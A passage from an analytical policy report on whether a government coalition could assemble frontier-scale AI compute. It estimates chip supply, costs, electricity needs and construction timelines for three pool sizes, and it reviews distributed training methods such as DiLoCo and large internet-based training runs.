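Nvidia calls projects that foreign governments support "sovereign AI". Sales to these projects made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states seem to own most of them. A government that paid part of the cost may have a right to some computing time, as the EU will at its gigafactories, but it usually can't decide how the whole site is used.

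Governments have the most control over public supercomputers, but these are small. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 and Japan's ABCI 3.0 about 6,100. If all three worked as one machine at 40% utilisation, they would need more than 13 months to repeat Grok 4's training run.

Scientists already compete for time on these machines and plan their work around it, and climate or drug researchers would object to losing a year's access. A coalition could reserve a fraction for early experiments, as Leicht suggests. A quarter of the three machines' capacity would be about 9,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train small models but not to test ideas at the scale that matters for frontier AI.

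In an emergency, a government could requisition a foreign company's data centre on its soil. It would get the chips but probably lose the owner's technicians and software support, and other companies would hesitate to build there. Ordinary contracts would be safer, and many owners would sell computing time for a high enough price. A coalition could perhaps assemble a hundred thousand H100-equivalents this way within a year, but it would need to buy new chips to get anywhere near the medium pool's 2.2 million.

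### The pools' orders and world output

World output is large enough for all three pools. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives sales estimates that add up to 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025, 3.0 million in the second and 3.9 million in the third. If the fourth quarter followed the trend, sales for the year came to about 14 million. That agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies buyers added about 13 million.

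Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 35 million H100-equivalents.

| Pool | Whole order, H100-equivalents | Share of 2025 sales | Share of 2026 sales | A quarter of the order, as a share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.36 million | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
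| Medium | 2.2 million | 16% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Large | 7 million | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The last column is the most realistic, since each pool would buy its chips over four years. (Epoch AI rates a Blackwell chip at 2.5 H100s rather than 2.3, which would raise every share by about a tenth.)

The small pool's 160,000 chips are fewer than South Korea expects from Nvidia, so suppliers could probably handle the order without much trouble. But the large pool would order as many chips as Nvidia shipped worldwide in roughly the first year of its Blackwell generation. Nvidia told investors that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, according to Epoch AI.

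Over four years, though, a large pool that bought only from Nvidia would be an important customer but not the largest. It would take about 8% of Nvidia's sales each year at the 2026 level, and a smaller share as output grew. Nvidia's top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes, so each accounts for 10–12% on average.

The coalition could also approach other suppliers. The next table gives sales figures for the third quarter of 2025 and prices for each company's newer chips at the time, excluding servers and buildings.

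| Designer | Sales, H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.4 million | $15,000–17,000 |
| Google | 0.8 million | about $5,000 |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | about $6,000 |
| AMD | 0.2 million | $10,000–11,000 |
| Huawei | 0.13 million | about $26,000 |

The low prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what the two companies pay their own suppliers. Google has begun to sell its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but an outside customer would pay a markup, and a European lab would be buying from a competitor. AMD is the most obvious alternative, but the small pool's order would have taken up nearly two quarters of AMD's sales at that rate, and AMD's chips come from the same factory in Taiwan. Huawei's chips are expensive for their performance, and a project that bought them would depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

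### Why there is a queue

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and the slowest one limits how many chips get finished. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the part of the chip that does the calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies that part with data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC then joins the two in a single package, and other companies build the packages into servers.

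Memory was probably the most constrained of these steps in late 2025. In December a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of his 25 years in the industry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI computing, because demand exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. The same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) described the whole supply chain as increasingly strained.

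In a shortage, a new customer gets chips only if someone else waits. According to IFP, another think tank, the seller can either fill the order from finished chips that others would have bought or use factory capacity that would have made chips for those buyers. Paying in advance for memory or packaging lines would eventually add supply, but hardly any within the first year or two.

A coalition would have to queue behind customers, such as Alphabet, that have already made long commitments. Nvidia has good reason to favor these customers because they buy chips every year and have buildings ready for them, whereas a pooled project might miss its construction dates or lose a member. The coalition could improve its position by signing for all four years at once and paying a deposit, if its members' budget rules allowed it.

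The US government can use export controls to stop sales of American-designed chips, so a large order would need at least its tacit consent. It already has a rule meant to prevent chip sales to China from delaying deliveries to American customers, and it could apply the same rule to sales to the coalition.

The wide coalition has some leverage because two of the three memory makers are South Korean. Seoul could in principle ask them to reserve memory for chips bound for coalition sites. But the memory makers sell to Nvidia and the other chip designers, which decide who gets the finished chips. The memory makers would not want to offend their best customers for a project that might fail. The core coalition has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. Withholding those machines would hurt TSMC, the coalition's own supplier, well before Europe got any chips from the move.

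### The cost of outbidding or waiting

A higher bid for chips would be affordable. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B200, a common Blackwell chip, at $37,000. That is about two-fifths of Leicht's $95,000 per chip, which includes the server and the building. If each pool had to pay 20% more for the chips alone, the cost would be:

Small: 160,000 × $37,000 × 20% ≈ $1.2 billion

Medium: 950,000 × $37,000 × 20% ≈ $7 billion

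Large: 3 million × $37,000 × 20% ≈ $22 billion

These sums are only 4–5% of each pool's budget, but American companies could match the offer. They are also short of chips, and unlike the coalition, they can earn money from each chip as soon as it is running. Any premium the coalition paid could only raise the price for everyone.

A coalition that delayed its purchases by a year could expect about 32% more computing power for the same money, because the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. Recent increases in memory prices may reduce that gain. If world sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the delay would also cut the coalition's share of new computing power by almost half.

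Chips that arrive late also have a shorter useful life at the frontier. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found that the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5). Nvidia began selling B200s in late 2024. If B200s follow the median, developers would stop training frontier models on them around late 2028. A project that began buying in 2027 and spread its orders evenly over four years would receive half of its chips after that date.

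The large pool would therefore have to buy newer generations of chips for most of its fleet. Nvidia has started to ship Rubin chips but recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Established customers will want the first large batches. If the pool hired its researchers on schedule but its chips came six months late, it would spend about $7 billion on staff while they had only rented chips to work with.

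## Electricity, sites and construction time

The likely host countries generate enough electricity for even the large pool, but delivering a gigawatt of it to one place is much harder. A coalition that decided in early 2027 to go ahead could open its first large site at the end of 2028 if everything went well. If its governments moved as slowly as they have on the EU's AI gigafactories, the site would open in 2031 or 2032.

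### What the pools would use

| Pool | Power | Electricity in a year at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 GW | 2.6 TWh |
| Medium | 1.7 GW | 15 TWh |
| Large | 5.5 GW | 48 TWh |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Greater London used 34.8 TWh in 2024, so the large pool would use over a third more than London. If it drew 7 GW, which is more likely, it would use 61 TWh a year.

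The next table sets the 48 TWh against rough figures for 2024.

| Host | Generation | Net exports | Large pool as a share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 540 TWh | 89 TWh | 9% |
| Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark | 440 TWh | about 45 TWh | 11% |
| Spain and Portugal | 310 TWh | about zero | 16% |
| Canada | 620 TWh | 10–20 TWh | 8% |
| Australia | 280 TWh | none | 17% |

France is an obvious candidate to host the large pool because it exports nearly twice the electricity the pool would need. But most of the buyers are other European countries, including Italy, Germany and Belgium, which would have to replace whatever France kept. The exports are therefore not spare electricity for the EU as a whole. Other developers also want this electricity. Europe 2031 forecasts 21 GW of AI data centres in Europe in 2031, of which France would have 37%, or 7.8 GW. At full load, these would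 use three-quarters as much electricity as France exported in 2024.

The Nordic electricity surplus is mostly in Sweden and Norway, though Norway belongs to neither coalition. Much of the surplus is in the far north, where the transmission lines to southern cities are often full. The far north therefore suits a training site, which doesn't need to be near its users.

Spain exports roughly as much electricity as Portugal imports, but Iberia has surplus solar power in the middle of the day, when prices often fall to almost zero.

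Canada generates the most electricity, but drought has cut its hydropower exports, and some provinces now ration new connections. Quebec requires ministerial approval for any new user above 5 MW. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited new large users to a total of 1.2 GW until 2028, which is less than the medium pool would need.

Australia has no neighbours to trade electricity with and plans to close the coal stations that still supply nearly half its power. It has plenty of room for solar farms, but a pool that built there would have to pay for most of its own generation.

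### Energy over a year and power at one site

Annual electricity totals can hide shortages. A training site draws power day and night, so it needs firm power, meaning power available at that site in every hour of the year. Even France, which usually exports more electricity than any other country in Europe, imported more than it exported in 2022, when many of its reactors were shut for repairs.

Solar panels in a sunny part of Europe average about a fifth of their rated output over a year. To supply 5.5 GW, the large pool would need about 27 GW of panels, almost half of what Europe installed in 2024. It would also need enough batteries for every night and a plan for cloudy weeks.

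A site that can switch off occasionally is much easier to connect. Grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. The International Energy Agency, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if these cut their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

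A pooled project could accept this condition more easily than a commercial cloud company, which can't simply stop serving its paying customers. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, so the operators could pause a run on a cold evening and resume it later.

### Building a one-gigawatt site

A developer starts by looking for land near a high-capacity power line. Two American campuses that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe take up 0.6 and 1.7 acres per megawatt, so a gigawatt would need 560 to 1,700 acres. Land is only around 1% of the total cost. Specialist companies often prepare several sites at once, get planning permission and sell the best ones. France has twelve sites with complete land permits, and four more near power stations where it promises an almost immediate grid connection.

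The grid connection usually takes longest. The grid operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and then has to build whatever is missing. In Scotland this takes roughly three years, and in the rest of Britain it can take five or more. Some requests in the queue are duplicates, because developers apply in several places for the same project. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests are dropped when the applicant has to pay. Reusing an old industrial site is faster. Europe 2031 points to Germany and Poland, where some closed plants still have connections of about a gigawatt.

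The developer also needs permits for the buildings, and for emissions if it burns gas on site. Approval times vary widely. Texas took eleven days to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene. In much of Europe, an environmental assessment with public consultation takes a year or more, and objectors can then go to court.

The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level it can use. Manufacturers make large transformers to order. The average wait in North America is over two years, and some buyers wait five.

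Generating power on site avoids part of this queue, but large gas turbines, of about 50 MW or more, take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, is sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and fuel cells take only three to four months but cost much more. Most operators use on-site gas only until the grid connection is ready, and it works better for a few hundred megawatts than for a gigawatt.

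The buildings are fairly simple, and a contractor can put up the first hall in about a year. Blackwell racks run too hot for air cooling alone, so the builders install pipes, pumps and chillers as each hall goes up.

Builders install the chips last, one hall at a time. Technicians first test the power and cooling under load, then check the chips and the cables between them, which can take a few months for a large hall. They test carefully because one faulty part can stop a whole training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

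These steps would take seven years or more if done one after another, but fast builders do most of them at once. They order transformers before they have all the permits, and put up the buildings while the grid company works on the connection. At New Carlisle, construction went ahead alongside the air-quality permitting. Only the last steps have to be done in order, because nobody can test a hall without power or run chips without cooling. The main drawback of working in parallel is risk. If a site never gets permission, a company that has ordered $50 million of transformers for it can use them elsewhere or take the loss, but a ministry would have to explain the purchase to its auditors.

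### Carnegie's timelines

In a June 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long it takes in ten countries to get a 100 MW AI data centre from project approval to running its first chips.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates for most of the remaining five countries (Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India) are between two and three years. The study did not cover Japan. The estimates assume a reasonably favourable region within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

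Each figure is the average of two cases, one in which the developer uses on-site gas until the grid connection arrives and one in which it waits for the grid. The American estimates are 18 months with on-site gas and 30 months without. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with averages of 13 and 25 months from 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, then added five months to each because connection queues have grown and the database may favour unusually fast projects.

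The study had far fewer examples from other countries. Its estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India depends heavily on two projects by one company, Colt. The study reports moderate to high confidence in its American figures, but only low to moderate confidence in the others. The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of months.

A coalition should also expect to take longer than the table suggests, because the figures leave out choosing the site and getting the first permits. They cover only the time until the first chips run, and under the study's assumptions, filling even a 100 MW site takes another year. An extreme example is a proposed 720 MW site in Northumberland, in northern England, which is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to its planning documents.

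### What a year's delay costs

The study's main finding comes from a financial model of the same 100 MW site, filled with Blackwell chips. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years, and the site's resale value at the end. It assumes that each chip initially earns $10 an hour, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. It discounts future money by 6% a year. On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and setbacks would reduce that value as follows.

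| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Gas prices double (on-site gas only) | $20 million |

A year's delay costs about 25% more than a doubling of electricity prices. Small changes in construction time can change how countries rank for value. The United States ranks second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but another year's delay would drop it to fifth, below Finland, Canada and India. Germany ranks last. Finland and Canada are in the core coalition. Finland does well because its agencies handle permits in parallel and its large wind farms leave it with spare power.

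The comparison between the costs of delay and electricity applies only at American prices. British industrial prices are about three times as high, so doubling them would cost around $1.3 billion by simple proportion, far more than a year's delay. A coalition should still build where it can build fastest, but in Britain it would also have to take the price of power into account.

The loss from delay may also look surprisingly small, given that the site would earn nearly $200 million a month once full. It is small because the model treats that income as postponed rather than lost, and postpones the purchase of the chips as well. This is reasonable for a company that can sell computing power whenever the site opens, but less so for a pooled project, which would already be paying its researchers and would fall further behind every month.

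Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar results for gigawatt sites, because most costs grow in proportion to size. If so, delaying every site by a year would cost about $1.6 billion for the small pool, $9 billion for the medium pool and $30 billion for the large pool, or around 6% of each pool's budget. These estimates value the chips at commercial rental rates, whether or not the pool has customers.

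In the model, one cheap way for governments to help is to shorten the wait for permits and power. Subsidising electricity costs much more and achieves less. Leicht's plan has no budget specifically for shortening the wait, although its grid funding could help.

### Abilene and the gigafactories

OpenAI's Texas data centre and the EU's gigafactories made their first visible progress at about the same time.

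| Date | Abilene, Texas | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Texas approves the gas turbines | The Commission announces the programme |
| April 2025 | | Plan for five sites, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| June 2025 | First chips arrive | 76 groups express interest |
| December 2025 | About 100,000 Blackwell chips running | |
| Early 2026 | | Regulation takes effect |
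| July 2026 | | Call for tenders opens |
| October 2026 | | No bids; deadline moves to 3 December |
| November 2026 | | Deadline moves to 30 December |
| Early 2027 | | Commission expects to choose the winners |

By the end of 2025, Abilene had more than twice the computing power the Commission had planned for one gigafactory. Its first phase took thirteen to sixteen months. Other sites have been about as quick. Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within eighteen months. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, but it started with an empty factory and ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits.

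The EU's bidding for AI gigafactories has gone badly so far. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid, which includes Telefónica and the bank Santander, as far from meeting the deadlines. A month later nobody had submitted an offer, according to the same newspaper's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The Commission then required more powerful chips, according to its *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This can force bidders to redesign their power and cooling and to raise more money. The latest extension puts the choice of winners about two years after the announcement, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

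When the call opened, the Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If the winners started in March 2027, they would have about fifteen months, roughly what Abilene needed. With the same start date, a site built at the German pace in Carnegie's table would open in September 2030. Mid-2028 now looks unrealistic for most bidders, though some may already have permits and a grid connection.

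Europe can build data centres. Mistral invested billions in them in France and Sweden while the Commission prepared its gigafactory call. Much of the gigafactories' delay came before construction, while the EU passed a regulation, settled who would pay and designed a competition. A pooled project would have to do all of that with more governments.

### The German gas terminals

Leicht believes governments can move much faster in an emergency, citing Germany, which built terminals for liquefied natural gas in ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the plan on 27 February 2022, and the first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven on 17 December.

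Germany waived many of its usual planning rules to achieve this. A special law, in force from 1 June 2022, let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment if a terminal would help to avert a gas shortage. It shortened the period for public inspection and objections to a couple of weeks, and it declared the terminals to be in the overriding public interest. Builders could start before they had final approval, and they drove the first pile into the seabed on 5 May, before the law took effect. Lawsuits went straight to the highest administrative court and did not stop construction while they were pending.

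A coalition could copy most of these measures for data centres. The measures might save a year or more in countries where permits and court cases cause the longest delays. But governments would need to argue that a frontier model was as urgent as heating homes, and judges might not agree. EU law allows exemptions from environmental assessment only in exceptional cases.

Germany's Wilhelmshaven gas terminal is a much weaker precedent for construction than for permitting. Germany leased the most complicated part, a ship built in 2018 that turns liquefied gas back into ordinary gas. It also extended an existing jetty and laid 26 km of pipeline, at a site a company had already studied for an earlier terminal project. Data centres have no equivalent of the ship. Waiving permits would not shorten a three-year wait for a turbine, though a government could pay other buyers a high price for their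 places in the queue.

The later terminals were also slower. A second terminal at Wilhelmshaven opened in 2025, well over a year late, and the one at Stade missed its planned start in the winter of 2023–24 by even more. The programme's cost more than doubled within its first year, to over €6 billion. The easiest site took ten months, but the large pool would need five or six one-gigawatt sites.

### What developers already plan to build

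Taking over projects already under way would be faster. Europe 2031 bases its forecast on a list of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. It forecasts that Europe will have about 2 GW by the end of 2026, followed by a tenfold increase in five years. The largest sites on the list, at 1 GW or more, are in France and Portugal, and sites of over 500 MW are due in Norway, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and Britain.

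The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. It makes no large deduction for cancelled projects because its list also omits plans not yet published. These two errors may partly offset each other, but they are unlikely to balance. Developers often announce sites before they have power or customers, and the grid requests that have disappeared suggest that many plans are speculative. If Europe built only half of the list, it would have around 10 GW in 2031, and the large pool would need more than half of that.

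Outside Europe, the United States and China, announced gigawatt-scale projects add up to almost 24 GW. Only 7.6 GW of this is in the wide coalition, in South Korea and Canada. The rest is in the United Arab Emirates, India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Europe 2031 describes multi-gigawatt projects in these countries as riskier than those in Europe or the United States.

Even with the full European programme, Europe would have little more than 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, about the same share as today. The world total is forecast to grow from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by then.

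These projects are valuable to a pool because they have permits and grid connections. The small pool needs only 0.3 GW and could probably lease part of one site. The medium pool would need two or three large sites, or a larger number of small ones if it could train a single model across them. Developers would want a good price, but some are still looking for customers, and a government with a long lease is an attractive tenant.

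### When each pool could be running

The following dates count from a decision in March 2027. They are rough estimates based on the cases above.

In the fast case, the coalition spends three months taking over sites that already have permits and a promised power supply. It then takes eighteen months to get the first chips running, the same as an American site with on-site gas. In the slow case, the medium and large pools spend two years choosing sites, as the EU has with the gigafactories, and then three years building. The small pool needs only one host, so it spends one year choosing in the slow case.

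| Pool | First large site, fast | First large site, slow | Full fleet, fast | Full fleet, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | end of 2028 | early 2031 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
| Medium | end of 2028 | early 2032 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |
| Large | end of 2028 | early 2032 | early 2031 | early 2036 |

The first site counts as open when its first hall is running, with perhaps 100–200 MW. Filling the rest of the fleet then takes six months (fast case) to a year (slow case) for the small pool, eighteen months to two years for the medium pool, and a little over two years to four years for the large pool. The fast dates also require the coalition to spend its money early. If it spread its chip orders evenly over four years, no pool would be complete before early 2031.

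The small pool has a fair chance of coming close to its fast date, since it could fit inside a project that someone else has already started. The large pool does not, because after its first site opened it would have to add about 2.4 GW a year, nearly two-thirds of the yearly growth that Europe 2031 forecasts for all developers in Europe combined. Canada and Australia could host some of the capacity, but 2033 seems a more realistic date for the full fleet. In the slow case, the first chips would be due for replacement before the last ones arrived.

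Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious scenario, in which Europe decides in 2026 to triple its share of the world's AI computing power. Most of the extra capacity comes online in 2030 and 2031, four to five years after the decision and between the fast and slow dates for the medium pool.

The two years that Leicht allows for deploying a frontier model would end in early 2029. Even in the fast case, the project's own chips would have been running for only a few months by then, so the researchers would have to do nearly all the work on rented machines.

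## Training one model across several countries

The medium pool would need two or three large sites and the large pool five or six, probably in different countries. Training one model across all of them looks feasible, since American companies already do something similar over very fast private links. Other methods work over cheaper, ordinary connections, but the largest complete training run that used them was about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's.

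### Why training usually happens in one place

In ordinary pre-training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. At every step, each group calculates a small correction to every parameter. The groups then average their corrections and all apply the same result, so the copies stay identical. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that one slow connection delays the entire job, because the other chips sit idle until the last results arrive.

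Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes. Each exchange is then 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), it takes:

16,000 gigabits ÷ 400 Gbps = 40 seconds

Many training steps are much shorter than that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows 4.8 seconds per step in its plan for a very large run. If the trillion-parameter model needed 5 seconds of computation per step, the chips would work for 5 seconds out of every 45, and training would take nine times as long.

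The problem is much smaller inside a data centre, where the chips have far more bandwidth between them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has 28,800 Gbps of bandwidth to the outside, 72 times as much as the link in the example.

### Faster links

One solution is to build a much faster link. Epoch AI designed a network of 23 sites next to existing gas power stations in the eastern United States, with 10 GW of chips in total and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, with the sites exchanging corrections at every step. Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, so training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Epoch estimated that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

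A coalition could manage with much less bandwidth. It would need 64,000 Gbps to exchange the trillion-parameter model's corrections in a quarter of a second, which is 5% of a step. Two pairs of optical fibres can carry that, according to Epoch's figures. Laying 2,000 km of cable at $53,000 per kilometre would cost about $106 million, less than 0.1% of the medium pool's budget. Permission to dig across several countries would probably be harder to get than the money, so leasing existing fibre would be better where it is available.

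Microsoft already has a network of this kind. It connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about as far apart as Paris and Rome, so that they could work on the same training job for OpenAI and others. One site would have been simpler for Microsoft's engineers, but finding enough land and power in one place was too hard. *Multicluster training*, a collection of public statements on the subject, quotes a Microsoft executive who put the network's capacity at up to 400,000 Gbps, six times what the example needs.

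Google trained the first Gemini model at several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed using more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to the same collection. Google later split Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart, as Epoch AI notes. These examples are good evidence that distance is not a fundamental obstacle. But the companies have said little about how much efficiency they lost, and none of them had to coordinate several governments.

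Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power there. Links between sites add points of failure, and the software for saving and restarting a run becomes more complicated. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide.

### DiLoCo

The other solution is to exchange results less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method for doing this called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies. An algorithm called the outer optimiser uses that average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next cycle from the updated model.

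Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared model at the start of the cycle, and θ_1 to θ_M are the sites' copies after H steps. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.94. The average change, Δ, is 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract this from 1.00 and set the parameter to 0.92, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's optimiser also uses momentum, which adjusts the update based on the direction in which earlier cycles moved the parameter. The DeepMind researchers found that this produced a much better model than plain averaging.

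With an exchange every 500 steps, the example looks very different:

500 steps × 5 seconds = 2,500 seconds of training

40 seconds ÷ 2,540 seconds ≈ 1.6% of the time spent on the exchange

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them one after another while training continues. The sites then need only enough bandwidth to send the whole 16,000-gigabit model once per 2,500-second cycle, which is 6.4 Gbps.

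Exchanging updates less often lowers the model's quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments lost only a little quality with 500 steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5, which would reduce the medium pool's 2.2 million H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million. In an earlier test on four machines, described in *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a model with 1.1 billion parameters needed only 20% more computing to match one trained on a single cluster.

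These penalties may be smaller for frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the study behind Epoch's figure for eight sites also found that DiLoCo works better as models get larger and beat ordinary training in some settings. A coalition training a very large model across three sites would benefit from both the model's size and the small number of sites.

The best recent evidence comes from Google, where Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided training among eight groups of chips and found no clear loss of quality in models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But the groups exchanged each fragment of the model once every 24 steps, so the result doesn't show that quality would hold up as well if they did so only once every 500. The choices for the trillion-parameter model are roughly as follows.

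| How often sites exchange | Link needed | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 64,000 Gbps | None |
| Every 24 steps, in the background | 133 Gbps | No clear loss up to 9 billion parameters |
| Every 500 steps, in the background | 6.4 Gbps | Small loss in early tests |

Exchanging every 24 steps seems best for sites on different continents. MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200,000 Gbps. An exchange at every step between Canada and Europe would use about a third of that, and one every 24 steps less than a thousandth. Sites within Europe could use dedicated fibre and avoid the question of model quality.

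### Sites that fail or open late

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one. The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes this requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the updated fragments. It waits briefly for slower sites, but only as long as this doesn't delay training. A site that has been offline copies the current model from another site and rejoins.

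Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with simulated failures, assuming that each chip would fail once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% for one large group that could continue without its failed parts. With 150,000 chips, about as many as the small pool would own, the figures were 98% and 88%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because chips seem to fail less often than the simulation assumed. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or one per chip every five or six years.

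A coalition would benefit from letting groups of chips train without waiting for each other, even if its chips were very reliable. Its sites would open years apart, with different generations of chips, and some might have to shut down when the local grid was short of power. Google's researchers mixed two generations of its chips in one run, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest, and the model was about as good as when all the groups waited for each other. They could also add groups in the middle of a run.

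*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2–5 Gbps. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would have been over the same connections.

### The largest runs so far

Small companies and volunteers have trained larger models than this over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest complete run and compares it with its predecessors. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a short test of a larger model. The table estimates the size of each run using the standard rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a short piece of text.

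| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Time spent training | Size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 82% | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 94.5% | 5 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 82% | 7 × 10^20 |

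Covenant-72B is impressive mainly because its participants had to send so little data. Each group trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over links with upload speeds of only about 0.1 Gbps. The software picked the 64 largest changes to the model out of every 4,096, rounded them heavily before sending them, and saved what it had left out for later rounds. This reduced the data more than 146-fold. INTELLECT-1 needed over eight minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size.

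The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. The two developers used different data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training. LLaMA-2-70B is also an older model, released in 2023.

Orion-100B's developers divided the model itself into 16 parts, so that no machine had to hold all of it, and the machines passed compressed intermediate results to each other at every step. It trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data centre. The company stopped the training after two days to save money, so the test showed that the system worked but did not produce a useful model. A coalition wouldn't need to divide the model, since each of its sites could easily hold a full copy.

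Covenant-72B's training run took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's. It used about 160 Blackwell chips at a time, whereas the small pool would have 160,000. Google's careful comparisons of quality used even smaller runs. The largest trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 17,000 times less than Grok 4. Several newer variants are meant for larger models, including *DiLoCoX*, which is for models above 100 billion parameters (*DiLoCoX*, 2025).

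Epoch AI thinks training over the internet would probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that organisers of such a run could gather enough chips this decade. A pooled project would have enough chips and would need to connect only a few sites. The risk is that problems missed by small tests appear at large scale, and a failed run could waste months of computing time on very expensive chips. It would be sensible to start with a much smaller run across two sites and compare the resulting model with one trained at a single site.

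### Work that spreads more easily

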